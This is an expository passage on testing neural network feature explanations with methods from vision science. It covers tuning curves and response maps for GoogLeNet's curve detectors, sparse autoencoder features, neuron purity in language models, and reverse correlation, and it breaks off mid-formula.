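# Testing what neural network features respond to with designed stimuli from vision science

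## What a feature explanation claims and how it can be tested

Vision scientists learn how an eye or a brain works partly by showing it stimuli they have designed, such as a bar at a known angle or a field of random dots. Because the experimenter controls the bar's angle, they can test how the response changes with it. Artificial neural networks allow the same kind of experiment. A researcher can give a network specially designed images or sentences and work out which of their properties the network's internal values depend on.

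A network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each computing a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. A unit is any single quantity that a researcher measures inside the network, and its activation is its value for a given input. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so a unit there might be one filter's output at one place, or that output averaged over the whole image. A unit's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect it. In the early layers of a convolutional network, the receptive field is a patch a few pixels wide. It grows from layer to layer, and for an averaged unit it is the entire image. The receptive field of a unit in a language model is a stretch of text.

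Some units respond to things with nothing obvious in common. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) shows one in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Sparse autoencoders are meant to work around this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active elements. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder computes a longer list $\mathbf{z}$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original as $\mathbf{h} \approx W\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$. Each entry $z_k$ is the activation of one feature, and the column $\mathbf{w}_k$ of $W$ is that feature's direction in activation space. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the hope that each feature stands for one thing a person can name. A feature is a measurable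 quantity inside a network, so it also counts as a unit.

A feature explanation states, in words or in a formula, which input property makes a unit respond. Explanations such as "this unit detects curves" or "this feature tracks grammatical number" are easy to write but also easy to get wrong.

Olah and colleagues synthesised an image to excite unit 143 in one of GoogLeNet's middle layers. The image shows two eyes and some downward-curving edges, which suggests the top of a dog's head. They then made several more such images, penalising them for resembling one another. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, but all of them showed fur. One of the photographs that excited the unit showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

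*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were historical statements that opened with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling documents and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and coats. A researcher with only one of these collections would have written a confident explanation of the neuron.

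### Where explanations come from

Most explanations start from the inputs that activate a unit most. For language models, the procedure is now largely automatic. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard version, in which a language model describes what a set of texts that activate the feature have in common. The description is then tested by whether another language model can use it to predict the feature's activation on new text. Careful versions also use examples that activate the feature less strongly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model that writes the description gets up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's activation range. The test includes up to 50 "harder negatives", which are texts where the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active.

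Top examples can leave a feature's meaning ambiguous because properties often occur together. A feature that responds to the letters "coff" and one that responds to the drink would behave alike on most text, though only the first would respond to "coffin". In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured how much ambiguity this leaves in sparse autoencoder features of image models. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a recent OpenAI model, the top-activating images for a feature and asked which of two new images would activate it more. They chose pairs that the image model represented as similar overall but that differed sharply on the feature in question. Across four image collections and two image models, accuracy ranged from 61% to 75%, where chance was 50%. Also showing images with low activation raised accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. A written description produced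 by the same GPT model led to lower accuracy than the top images in every setting, so the descriptions left out some useful information.

Optimised images are the main alternative. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how the unit's activation $a$ changes with each pixel of the image $\mathbf{x}$, and takes many small steps uphill:

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \mathbf{x}}$$

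where $\eta$ sets the step size. Olah and colleagues argue that this separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. In photographs a dog's eye comes with a dog's face around it. The optimisation has no reason to draw the face unless the face raises the activation.

Optimising an image to activate a unit strongly mostly produces fine-grained noise that doesn't resemble anything recognisable. To get a readable picture, researchers penalise fine detail, jitter and rotate the image between steps, or add a learned model of what photographs look like. All of these methods affect the result, and with a learned model it is hard to tell which parts of the picture are due to the unit and which to the model. The finished picture can also combine eyes, fur, curves and a colour without showing which of them the unit responds to. And because it is only one image with very high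 activation, it leaves most of the unit's behaviour undescribed.

### How well the pictures help people predict

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) showed people images optimised to activate a unit, then asked which of two photographs would activate it more. People were right 82% of the time, and did better when they were shown strongly activating photographs instead of optimised images. The test is lenient, though, because someone who thinks the unit responds to dogs will usually pick the right photograph even if it responds to fur.

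In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly excited a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square 90 pixels on a side. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy that they thought excited it more. Because both copies show the same photograph, a participant has to know which part of it matters to the unit to do this well.

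The experiment ran online with 323 people. With optimised images as references, participants chose correctly 68% of the time according to the paper's abstract and 67% according to its results section. They scored 66 to 67% with photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture, and 60% with no reference images. Always picking the copy in which the main object stayed visible, which requires no knowledge of the unit, would have scored 63%. Two of the experimenters took the test and beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 percentage points, so carelessness explains little of the low accuracy. Accuracy varied considerably between units, and a few were easy. The study covers one network and one way of optimising images, and a square of fixed size is a crude way to hide part of an image. Still, the results considerably weaken the idea that optimised images show people causes they can't see in photographs.

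Experiments with people are expensive, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a formula. Their Machine Interpretability Score automates the more lenient test, the one with two different photographs. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be sets of images that excite a unit most and least, $q^+$ and $q^-$ two further images from the same extremes, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity of an image to a set, as computed by a model fitted to human judgements of similarity. With

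$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-),$$

the predicted chance of a correct choice is $\sigma\big(\alpha[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small share of the human data. The score is the average over 20 such pairs.

The score correlates with human scores at 0.98 for averages over whole models and at 0.80 for single units, where noise in the human data limits the correlation to about 0.82. It also predicted which units 236 new participants would find easy or hard. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then used it to evaluate more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with paid participants. Models that classified images better tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. An exploratory comparison found no systematic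 advantage for sparse autoencoder features over the original units.

A high score means that the images that excite a unit most look alike and look different from those that excite it least. If every top image shows a furry dog, the score can't be used to tell whether the unit responds to fur or to dogs, because both explanations pass the test equally well in all 835 models.

### Three questions

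"This feature tracks sentiment" can mean several things. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, distinguishes a feature that predicts a text's sentiment, one that a researcher can turn up to steer the sentiment of the output, and one that the model itself uses to judge sentiment. Each meaning needs its own test. It helps to separate three questions when applying the methods of vision science.

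The input question is which properties of the input drive the unit. The use question is whether the unit affects the network's output. The generalisation question is whether the explanation still holds for inputs unlike those already tested.

An answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the others. A feature might respond only to French text without affecting any later layer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) lists sparse autoencoder features that are selective but not causal among the field's known failures. Neuron 221 shows how generalisation can fail. When Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the exercise with 25 randomly chosen neurons, two annotators agreed on a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of them, but on average a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four text collections. Randomly chosen directions in activation space looked just as meaningful. The patterns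 differ between collections partly because each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences from two collections may have little in common.

### Changing the input on purpose

Showing the network a furry cushion might establish whether a feature responds to fur or to dogs, which collecting more photographs of dogs will not do. Deliberately changing a stimulus is a causal intervention in the usual sense, because the change no longer depends on whatever made fur and dogs occur together in the photographs.

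Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) define the idea formally in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*. Let $T$ be a response to an image $I$, such as a person's answer or whether a recorded neuron fires above some threshold. Two images belong to the same observational class if $T$ is equally probable given either one as it occurs in the world, meaning they have the same $P(T \mid I)$. They belong to the same causal class if $T$ is equally probable when an experimenter produces either one and changes nothing else, meaning they have the same $P(T \mid \mathit{man}(I=i))$. The visual cause of $T$ is the variable whose value identifies an image's causal class. Informally, it is the shortest description of an image that still predicts how the response will change if someone alters the image.

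Their example uses images of black bars. A horizontal bar makes $T$ more likely. A hidden condition also makes $T$ more likely, without acting through the image, and adds a vertical bar to the image. In collected data, the two kinds of bar predict $T$ equally well. But drawing in a vertical bar by hand changes neither the hidden condition nor the probability of $T$, so the vertical bar is a spurious correlate, while the horizontal bar is the visual cause.

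A unit in a network with fixed weights and no randomness is a simpler case in one respect, because its activation depends only on the input and no hidden condition can affect it. Strictly speaking, the visual cause of the activation is the whole function that the network computes from pixels to that unit, which is exact but unreadable. A feature explanation replaces this function with a few words, which may be the wrong ones because several candidate properties vary together in the available images.

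A confound is a property that changes together with the one under test and could produce the same result. Chalupka and colleagues' definition of an intervention requires the experimenter to change the image so that the candidate cause takes a new value while the spurious correlate keeps its old one. They concede that this is sometimes impossible, since both properties may depend on the same pixels. The same problem arises in text, where turning "keys" into "key" changes the grammatical number but also the spelling, the length and how common the word is.

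Deliberate changes can therefore mislead too. When Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues laid a plain square over a dog's head, the square hid the head but also added four straight edges. They compared two squares of equal size, which controls for some of this but not for how sharply each square stood out from its surroundings. Automatic editing is riskier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows two edits of a face meant to change an image classifier's output from "not smiling" to "smiling". One changed the mouth, while the other left the mouth alone and made a watermark in the picture more opaque.

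An explanation also implies that some properties of the stimulus, such as position, size or background, should not affect the feature's response. These are called nuisance variables, and which properties count as nuisance variables depends on the explanation. A grammatical feature, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out, should keep tracking its contrast when the words change, while a feature for one particular word need not respond when that word is replaced. A test should therefore vary the nuisance variables as well as the property in question. Some automated systems now take a similar approach. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an AI agent propose competing explanations of a feature and write targeted control prompts to distinguish them, which produced better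 explanations than writing them in a single pass.

Tests with designed stimuli address the input question and, if the stimuli are varied enough, the generalisation question, but they cannot answer the use question by themselves. A change to the input reaches every unit whose receptive field covers it, so any of those units may have caused a change in the output. To find out what one unit contributes, a researcher has to hold the input fixed and change the unit. The best-known way to do this is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from a run on another input. However, activation patching can show where information is without showing what it is.

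Internal interventions can shed some light on the input question as well. Gu and colleagues multiply a feature's activation by a factor $\gamma$, which shifts the image model's internal state to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\mathbf{w}_k,$$

and then use a decoder network to turn the altered state back into a picture. In one case, photographs with high and low activation left it open whether a feature concerned pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or birds in flight. When they raised the feature, the tail in the rebuilt picture turned white. Adding such pictures to the photographs improved GPT-5.6-Terra's predictions in seven of eight settings, by at most 1.8 points. The gain is small, and the control is loose: for features of this kind the measured activation moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

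### Physiology and psychophysics

Two older disciplines have long dealt with the input question. One is single-neuron physiology, which records the activity of one nerve cell while an animal looks at stimuli. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists its main tools, including the tuning curve, which plots a cell's response against one parameter of the stimulus, and models fitted to the cell's responses to natural scenes. These tools can describe a cell's responses exhaustively without showing what the cell does for perception or behaviour. To learn that, physiologists use internal interventions, activating or silencing cells directly with, for instance, electric current or light. Explanations of neurons and of network features are starting to look alike. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) described neurons from two visual areas of the monkey brain in words and generated new images from those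 descriptions. For most neurons, the new images produced the same extremes of response as the original images, though not always the same exact levels.

Psychophysics measures how the properties of a stimulus relate to what an observer perceives or reports. In a typical experiment, a person looks at simple grey lines or dots and responds when a particular one appears. The studies by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues are psychophysics, with people as the subjects and pictures meant to show what a unit responds to as the stimuli. A direct test of an explanation uses the network as the subject and measures its responses to stimuli.

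Researchers have proposed studying neural networks with experimental methods from psychology and neuroscience since at least 2019. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) described doing cognitive neuroscience "in silico" and noted that an experimenter can show a network millions of stimuli and record every unit, which no physiologist can do with a brain. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, proposed giving networks the same kinds of laboratory tests as human participants, though their aim was better models of human behaviour. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argued that interpretability researchers should pin down a behaviour with controlled experiments before they look for its mechanism. Their example is an experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues with images such as a cat with an elephant's skin, which showed that convolutional classifiers relied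 more on texture than on shape. That finding is about whole networks and doesn't establish what any single unit responds to. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) goes furthest, proposing psychophysics as a general method for studying any continuous quantity that a model represents, such as a probability or a degree of similarity. It combines measurements of how finely a language model tells magnitudes apart with interventions on the model's internal state.

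## Varying one property at a time: tuning curves and response maps

Physiologists' method of measuring tuning curves works almost unchanged on artificial networks. A researcher changes one property of the stimulus in small steps and records the unit's activation at each. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) explains that, for cells in the eye, a flat curve means the response does not depend on the property, and a peak means the cell is selective for the value at the peak. For instance, some retinal cells fire strongly when an object moves in one direction and hardly at all when it moves the opposite way.

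### From an explanation to a curve

The explanation "this unit detects curves" doesn't specify which curves, so the researcher first has to restate it using quantities they can set. An arc has an orientation $\theta$ and a curvature $\kappa$, which is one divided by its radius. The restated explanation might predict that the activation peaks at one orientation, falls as the arc turns away from it, and fades as the arc flattens into a straight line. The researcher then draws arcs across the whole range of both parameters, including values at which the explanation predicts no response.

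The experimenter also has to decide how to handle the nuisance variables, the properties not being tested. Keeping the line's thickness, colour and position constant gives a clean curve, but it may apply only to those values. The alternative is to vary them and average the results. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) did this for a model of a mouse's visual cortex, using striped patterns called gratings and averaging its orientation curves over the width and position of the stripes. It then measured the effect of stripe width separately, only at each unit's best orientation. This takes fewer measurements than testing every combination, but it can miss cases where the effect of width depends on orientation. If a unit responded to wide stripes when they were vertical and narrow ones when they were horizontal, the width curve would show only one of those preferences.

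*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) plotted tuning curves using the maximum activation instead of the average. Each point is the highest activation that any arc at that angle produced, across all curvatures and positions in the image. Such a curve shows whether a unit can respond at a given angle, but a single unusual arc can raise a point on it.

A unit can also be tuned to more than one property. *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (2026) used stimuli that varied only in pitch or only in tempo to test networks that generate sound. Most units responded to both properties, and fewer than 1% responded to neither. So even when a unit has a clear tuning curve for pitch, researchers have to measure its curves for other properties before calling it a pitch detector.

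Recording the activation before rectification is usually best. A unit in GoogLeNet computes a weighted sum $u$ of values from the layer below and outputs $\max(0,u)$, so every negative sum becomes zero. A stimulus that just fails to excite the unit therefore produces the same output as one that strongly suppresses it.

The next step is to fit a formula to the measurements. A common choice is a Gaussian bump on a baseline:

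$$a(\theta) = b + A\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(\theta,\theta_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $d(\theta,\theta_0)$ is the smaller angle between the stimulus and the unit's preferred orientation $\theta_0$, the centre of the bump. If the explanation is right about the nuisance variables, changing them should not move $\theta_0$. The width $\sigma$ measures how specific the unit is. At about $1.2\sigma$ from the centre, the response falls to half its peak height above the baseline. The baseline $b$ is the activation when the arc is present but points well away from $\theta_0$.

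If a unit's activation rises from 0 to 10 as an arc turns to the preferred orientation, that supports the claim that the unit responds to arcs at this orientation. If it rises only from 8 to 10, most of the response comes from something all the drawings share, such as a dark line on a pale background. To compare units, researchers often express these values in standard deviations of each unit's activation on ordinary images.

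It also matters how well the bump fits the data. *TAVAE* (2026), which models the visual cortex, fitted both a von Mises function (the circular counterpart of a Gaussian) and a constant to each unit's responses to gratings. It counted a unit as orientation-selective only if $R^2$, the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, was at least 0.5 higher for the von Mises function. The best constant has an $R^2$ of zero, so the von Mises function had to account for at least half the variation. Of 1,799 units, 1,415 passed. A unit with two equal peaks could fail this test even if its response depended heavily on orientation, so it helps to look at the plots too.

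A good fit doesn't rule out other explanations. Every drawing of a curve also contains an edge, so a unit that responds to any edge at the right orientation could produce a convincing tuning curve for arcs. To test the closest alternative explanation, experimenters can build stimuli for which the two explanations predict different results, then repeat the procedure.

### The curve detectors in GoogLeNet

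In 2020, the team that later published *Curve Circuits* (2021) carried out most of these steps on ten units in layer mixed3b of GoogLeNet, which their articles call InceptionV1. They examined unit 379, written 3b:379, most closely. They proposed that each unit responds to curves at one orientation, that its activation falls as the curve rotates away from that orientation, and that brightness, texture and colour make little difference.

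This approach follows earlier work in physiology by Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor, who tested cells in V4, an intermediate area of the monkey's visual cortex, with shapes built by combining convex and concave pieces of outline. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) describes a later version of the set, with 30 such shapes in up to eight orientations each.

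The team started with photographs. Unit 3b:379 has a positive activation in only 11% of cases, and its average activation before rectification is about −200. The images that excited it most contained curves like the one in its optimised image. Those that left it near zero tended to contain straight lines or no arcs, and those that suppressed it most contained curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the one in the optimised image. After rectification, the last two groups would have looked identical.

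One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into four categories: a curve at the right orientation, an imperfect curve, a curve more than 45 degrees off, and no curve. The images came in equal numbers from successive bands of activation. The categories separated well by activation, but many images that activated the unit were labeled "no curve". The team traced which parts of these images had raised the activation and found faint curves in many of them. They may well be right, but this is weaker evidence than the blind labels because by then they knew what they were looking for.

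Strong activations are so rare that most images with curves produce weak activations or none, which makes the responses harder to interpret. The team therefore weighted each activation $a$ by how often it occurs, using $a\,p(a)$, its contribution to the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that average. The rest is a mixture of labelling errors and real responses to other things, and the labels aren't enough to separate the two.

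Photographs also show more than the curve being tested. Many of those that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, and the radius of a curve in a photograph isn't known. So the team drew their own curves, varied orientation and curvature together, and plotted the activation as a map with one parameter on each axis. The best of these simple line drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs.

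The region of high activation in the map is a triangle because more curved arcs excite the unit over a wider range of rotations. An arc of length $L$ and curvature $\kappa$ turns through an angle of $\kappa L$, so a nearly straight arc contains the unit's preferred orientation only when it is rotated to almost exactly the right angle, while a full circle contains it at every rotation. The width $\sigma$ of an orientation tuning curve therefore depends partly on the curvature of the arcs, and a researcher who tested only one curvature could easily mistake the width for a fixed property of the unit.

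Up close, the triangle contains thin, irregular bands of higher and lower activation, and a change in orientation or curvature that a person would barely notice can move the activation by several standard deviations. The team saw the same thing in simple edge-detecting units in the network's second layer. They concluded that these units are fragile, and expected them to be even more fragile when all the pixels can vary freely instead of just two parameters.

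On average, 3b:379 responds to curves at a particular orientation, but two nearly identical curves can give quite different activations, and a Gaussian fitted to the points hides that variation. A coarse set of orientations might also fall mostly on high or low bands by chance. Finer steps would help, as would several copies of each arc with tiny shifts in position, which would show how much of the banding comes from the exact pixels a thin line covers.

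### Angles, edges and colours

The unit responds to arcs with a wide range of radii. It even responds somewhat to a straight edge, which is an arc of infinite radius, if the edge lies within a narrow band of orientations. The unit might therefore respond to any shape with the right orientation, rather than to curves specifically. The team tested this with angles (two straight lines that meet at a corner).

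On the map for angles, the activation forms two thin lines. Each marks the rotations at which one side of the angle lies along the preferred curve. Activation is highest where the lines touch, at the point where the whole angle looks most like that curve. The team then rounded off the corner in stages. At each stage, the highest activation rose and the space between the lines filled in, until the map showed the familiar triangle.

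Rounding the corner raised the peak, which should not have happened if any edge at the right orientation were enough. The result counts against that explanation, but it also shows that angles and edges excite the unit to a lesser degree, so "detects curves" is shorthand for a graded preference. The team acknowledged that they couldn't draw every other shape, and chose angles as a good test case.

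They also drew variants with the curve filled in or in colour. These confirmed that lighting and colour make little difference to the response, as the photographs had suggested.

### Which claims the drawings support

The team separated four claims about the curve units. Causality means that the curve itself, not something that tends to accompany curves, drives the unit. Generality means that the unit responds to many kinds of curve. Purity means that the unit has no meaningful second function. Family means that the units together cover all orientations.

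The team's drawings are good evidence for its claim of generality because they varied radius, orientation, fill and colour separately, which no collection of photographs would do. The claim does need to allow for the irregular bands.

For causality, the team relied mainly on optimised images and on tracing which parts of an image raise the activation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article in the same series, defends this use of optimised images, but an optimised image doesn't show which of its properties activates the unit. The optimised images for curve units show a curve, strongly contrasting colours on either side of it, and a row of short lines sticking out from it like the teeth of a comb. The team called this last effect combing and had several possible explanations for it, but did not clearly favour any. The drawings are better evidence of causality than what the team relied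 on, because a plain arc on an empty background excites the unit without a clock, combing or contrasting colours.

The drawings give purity the weakest support of any claim, because they can reveal a second function only if it involves something the researcher thought to draw. Optimised images, not the maps, revealed the combing. To assess purity, the team relied on the hand-sorted photographs and concluded from them that any second function must be rare.

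Testing a unit only with drawings can mislead, as another GoogLeNet unit shows. On the curve tests, unit 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, looks like a detector of upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the team decided that "tilted circle detector" was a better description.

### How many curve detectors there are

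To check whether the units form a family that covers all orientations, the team plotted their tuning curves around a circle, with distance from the centre showing activation. The ten units in mixed3b cover most orientations but leave two wide gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Units that respond to curves at two different orientations partly fill these gaps.

The gaps depend on what one counts as a unit. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer and tested the resulting features with the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known units, and others peaked at orientations where no unit had. One double-curve unit split mainly into three features, two with a single peak and one with two peaks. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the double-peaked feature shrank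 and the single-peaked ones grew, which suggests that the double-peaked feature was partly a product of the method.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, took this further with an autoencoder that assigns a block of several directions to each feature instead of one. A single block stayed active for curves at every orientation. As the drawn curve rotates through a full turn, the block's contribution to the layer's activations traces a closed loop $\mathbf{m}(\theta)$, which one can write as a sum of waves around its average:

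$$\mathbf{m}(\theta) = \mathbf{m}_0 + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \left(\mathbf{p}_\omega \cos\omega\theta + \mathbf{q}_\omega \sin\omega\theta\right)$$

The first three waves account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The second wave has the same value for curves that face opposite ways. Fel and colleagues offer this to explain why the responses of some curve units in GoogLeNet repeat when the curve is rotated by half a turn.

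On this view, each unit's tuning curve is roughly $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{m}(\theta)$, where $\mathbf{m}(\theta)$ is the loop all the units share and $\mathbf{w}$ is the direction along which that unit reads it. The first wave alone would give every unit a broad cosine that is positive over half the circle, so narrower peaks need the higher waves. This view strengthens the claim that the network represents curves at all orientations, but it makes "ten curve detectors" look more like a fact about how researchers divided up the layer.

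### The same method on other units

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b. Nobody had predicted these units, though anyone might expect a vision network to detect curves. Each unit seemed to respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other, as at the boundary between a sharp foreground and a blurred background. The designed stimuli had a fine pattern on one half and a coarse one on the other, and varied in the orientation of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full circle. Trying several ratios also showed whether the orientation preference persisted when the patterns changed.

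The closest alternative explanation is that these units detect the boundaries of objects. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* rejects this because in some photographs the units respond where there is no such boundary, for example where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen. A designed stimulus with the same texture on both sides of a sharp change in brightness would test this more decisively, by showing whether the response disappears.

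The article also divides the connections from earlier layers into two groups, one apparently carrying fine texture and the other coarse texture. On images with a single frequency, each group's response depended mainly on the frequency and hardly on orientation, so the researchers could average over orientation to get a simple tuning curve for each group. They found similar detectors in three other image networks, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers.

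*Curve Circuits* works out from GoogLeNet's weights how the curve units compute their responses, then tests that explanation by building a small network by hand on the same principles. The hand-built units responded approximately like the originals to the same drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test, since a vague explanation can't be turned into working weights. But the comparison varies only radius and orientation, and two networks that agree on line drawings could still differ on photographs.

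### Testing both signs of an activation

The purity claim has also been made about language models. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had worked on the curve detectors, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most single neurons in these models' MLP layers have one main job. These layers process each position in the text separately. The paper counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

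Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many of the weak activations are counted. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to text about the Titanic and weakly to text about other voyages and steam engines. The curve team had the same difficulty with angles and straight edges.

The two signs need separate treatment because of how these neurons work. A neuron in many current language models computes

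$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}},$$

where $g$ and $u$ are two different weighted sums of its inputs. When $g$ is strongly negative the result is close to zero, so $g$ acts as a gate. When the gate is open, $u$ determines the sign. The neuron then adds $a\mathbf{w}$ to the model's internal state, where $\mathbf{w}$ is its output direction. In GoogLeNet, rectification removes negative values before any later layer receives them. Here they pass through and push the state in the opposite direction.

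*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This neuron makes the word "John" more likely, both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. It does so only through negative activations, and an automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

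Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is about what neurons contribute, not which inputs they respond to. The John neuron responds to two quite unrelated topics, so someone who looked only at its inputs would reasonably call it impure.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a different Qwen model. Its neurons had most of their influence when their activation was above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Most had either one function or one that far outweighed the rest, though some were mixed. Given a neuron's description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the test lenient in the same way as the easier picture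 tests. Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write new text, which drove neurons beyond anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This designed stimulus shows that a description captures something that strongly excites the neuron but, like a 24-standard-deviation curve, it doesn't rule out that other things do too.

Other work supports studying neurons directly but doesn't settle how pure they are. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number rose from about 14,000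 to about 286,000, which is a lot to explain. A planned labelling study to test the 90% figure had not appeared by the end of November 2026.

A tuning experiment needs a separate explanation, rival explanation and set of stimuli for each sign of the activation. The inputs with the lowest activation are the place to start for the negative side. *Letting the neural code speak* describes monkey neurons using both the images that excite a cell most and those that excite it least. In the Gaussian formula, the negative side appears as a trough, with $A$ below zero. Averaging activations of both signs can cancel a real effect, and taking absolute values merges two functions into one.

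Rotating a single drawing of a curve was enough to cover both the positive and negative activations of 3b:379, because its most negative activations come from curves that face the wrong way. In a language model, a neuron's positive and negative activations may be unrelated. If the positive ones track legal terms and the negative ones track French place names, varying the legal terms would never make the activation negative.

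## Reverse correlation: recovering a template from responses to noise

A tuning curve can only show the effect of something the researcher thought to vary. In reverse correlation, the researcher varies the whole stimulus at once by showing random noise to an observer, which can be a person, a nerve cell or a unit in a network. The researcher records the response to each noise pattern, then finds what the patterns that produced strong responses have in common.

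The method comes partly from detection experiments. In 1971 the psychologists Ahumada and Lovell asked listeners whether bursts of noise contained a faint tone, and used the random differences between bursts to work out which frequencies the listeners relied on. Ahumada later did the same with images, asking people whether two short lines in a noisy picture were aligned.

Physiologists developed a similar technique for single cells. They show an animal a flickering random pattern, collect the stretch of stimulus just before each spike (a nerve cell's brief electrical pulse), and average these stretches to get the spike-triggered average. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006), in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, note that it has been widely used on auditory neurons, retinal cells and the simpler cells of the visual cortex.

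### The linear observer

Both techniques rest on the same simple model. Write the image as a list of numbers $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{n}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ is a signal, such as a faint shape, and $\mathbf{n}$ is the noise added to it. A linear observer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The list of weights $\mathbf{k}$ is the observer's template:

$$d = \mathbf{k}\cdot(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{n}) + \varepsilon$$

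The observer answers "A" if the decision variable $d$ is above some criterion and "B" otherwise. The term $\varepsilon$ is internal noise, the random variation that makes a person give different answers to the same image on different trials. $\varepsilon$ is zero in a network with fixed weights and no randomness.

Suppose the noise is white and Gaussian, meaning that each pixel gets its own independent value from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any noise pattern is the sum of a multiple of the template and a remainder at right angles to it. The remainder contributes nothing to $d$. With white Gaussian noise it is also independent of the part along the template, so it averages to zero on trials answered "A" and on trials answered "B". The part along the template does affect the answer, so its average is positive on "A" trials and negative on "B" trials. Subtracting one average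 from the other therefore leaves a multiple of the template. For trials with the same signal,

$$E[\mathbf{n}\mid A]-E[\mathbf{n}\mid B] = \frac{\sigma^2\,\phi(z)}{\sigma_d\,p_A\,p_B}\;\mathbf{k}.$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the proportions of each answer, $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of $d$, $z$ is the distance from the average of $d$ to the criterion in units of $\sigma_d$, and $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. Everything in front of $\mathbf{k}$ is a positive number. Internal noise makes it smaller but doesn't change the pattern.

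Most experiments use two signals, so there are four combinations of signal and answer. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler (2002) analysed how best to combine them. Let $\bar{\mathbf{n}}_{AB}$ be the average noise on trials where the signal was A and the answer was "B", and so on. The classification image is

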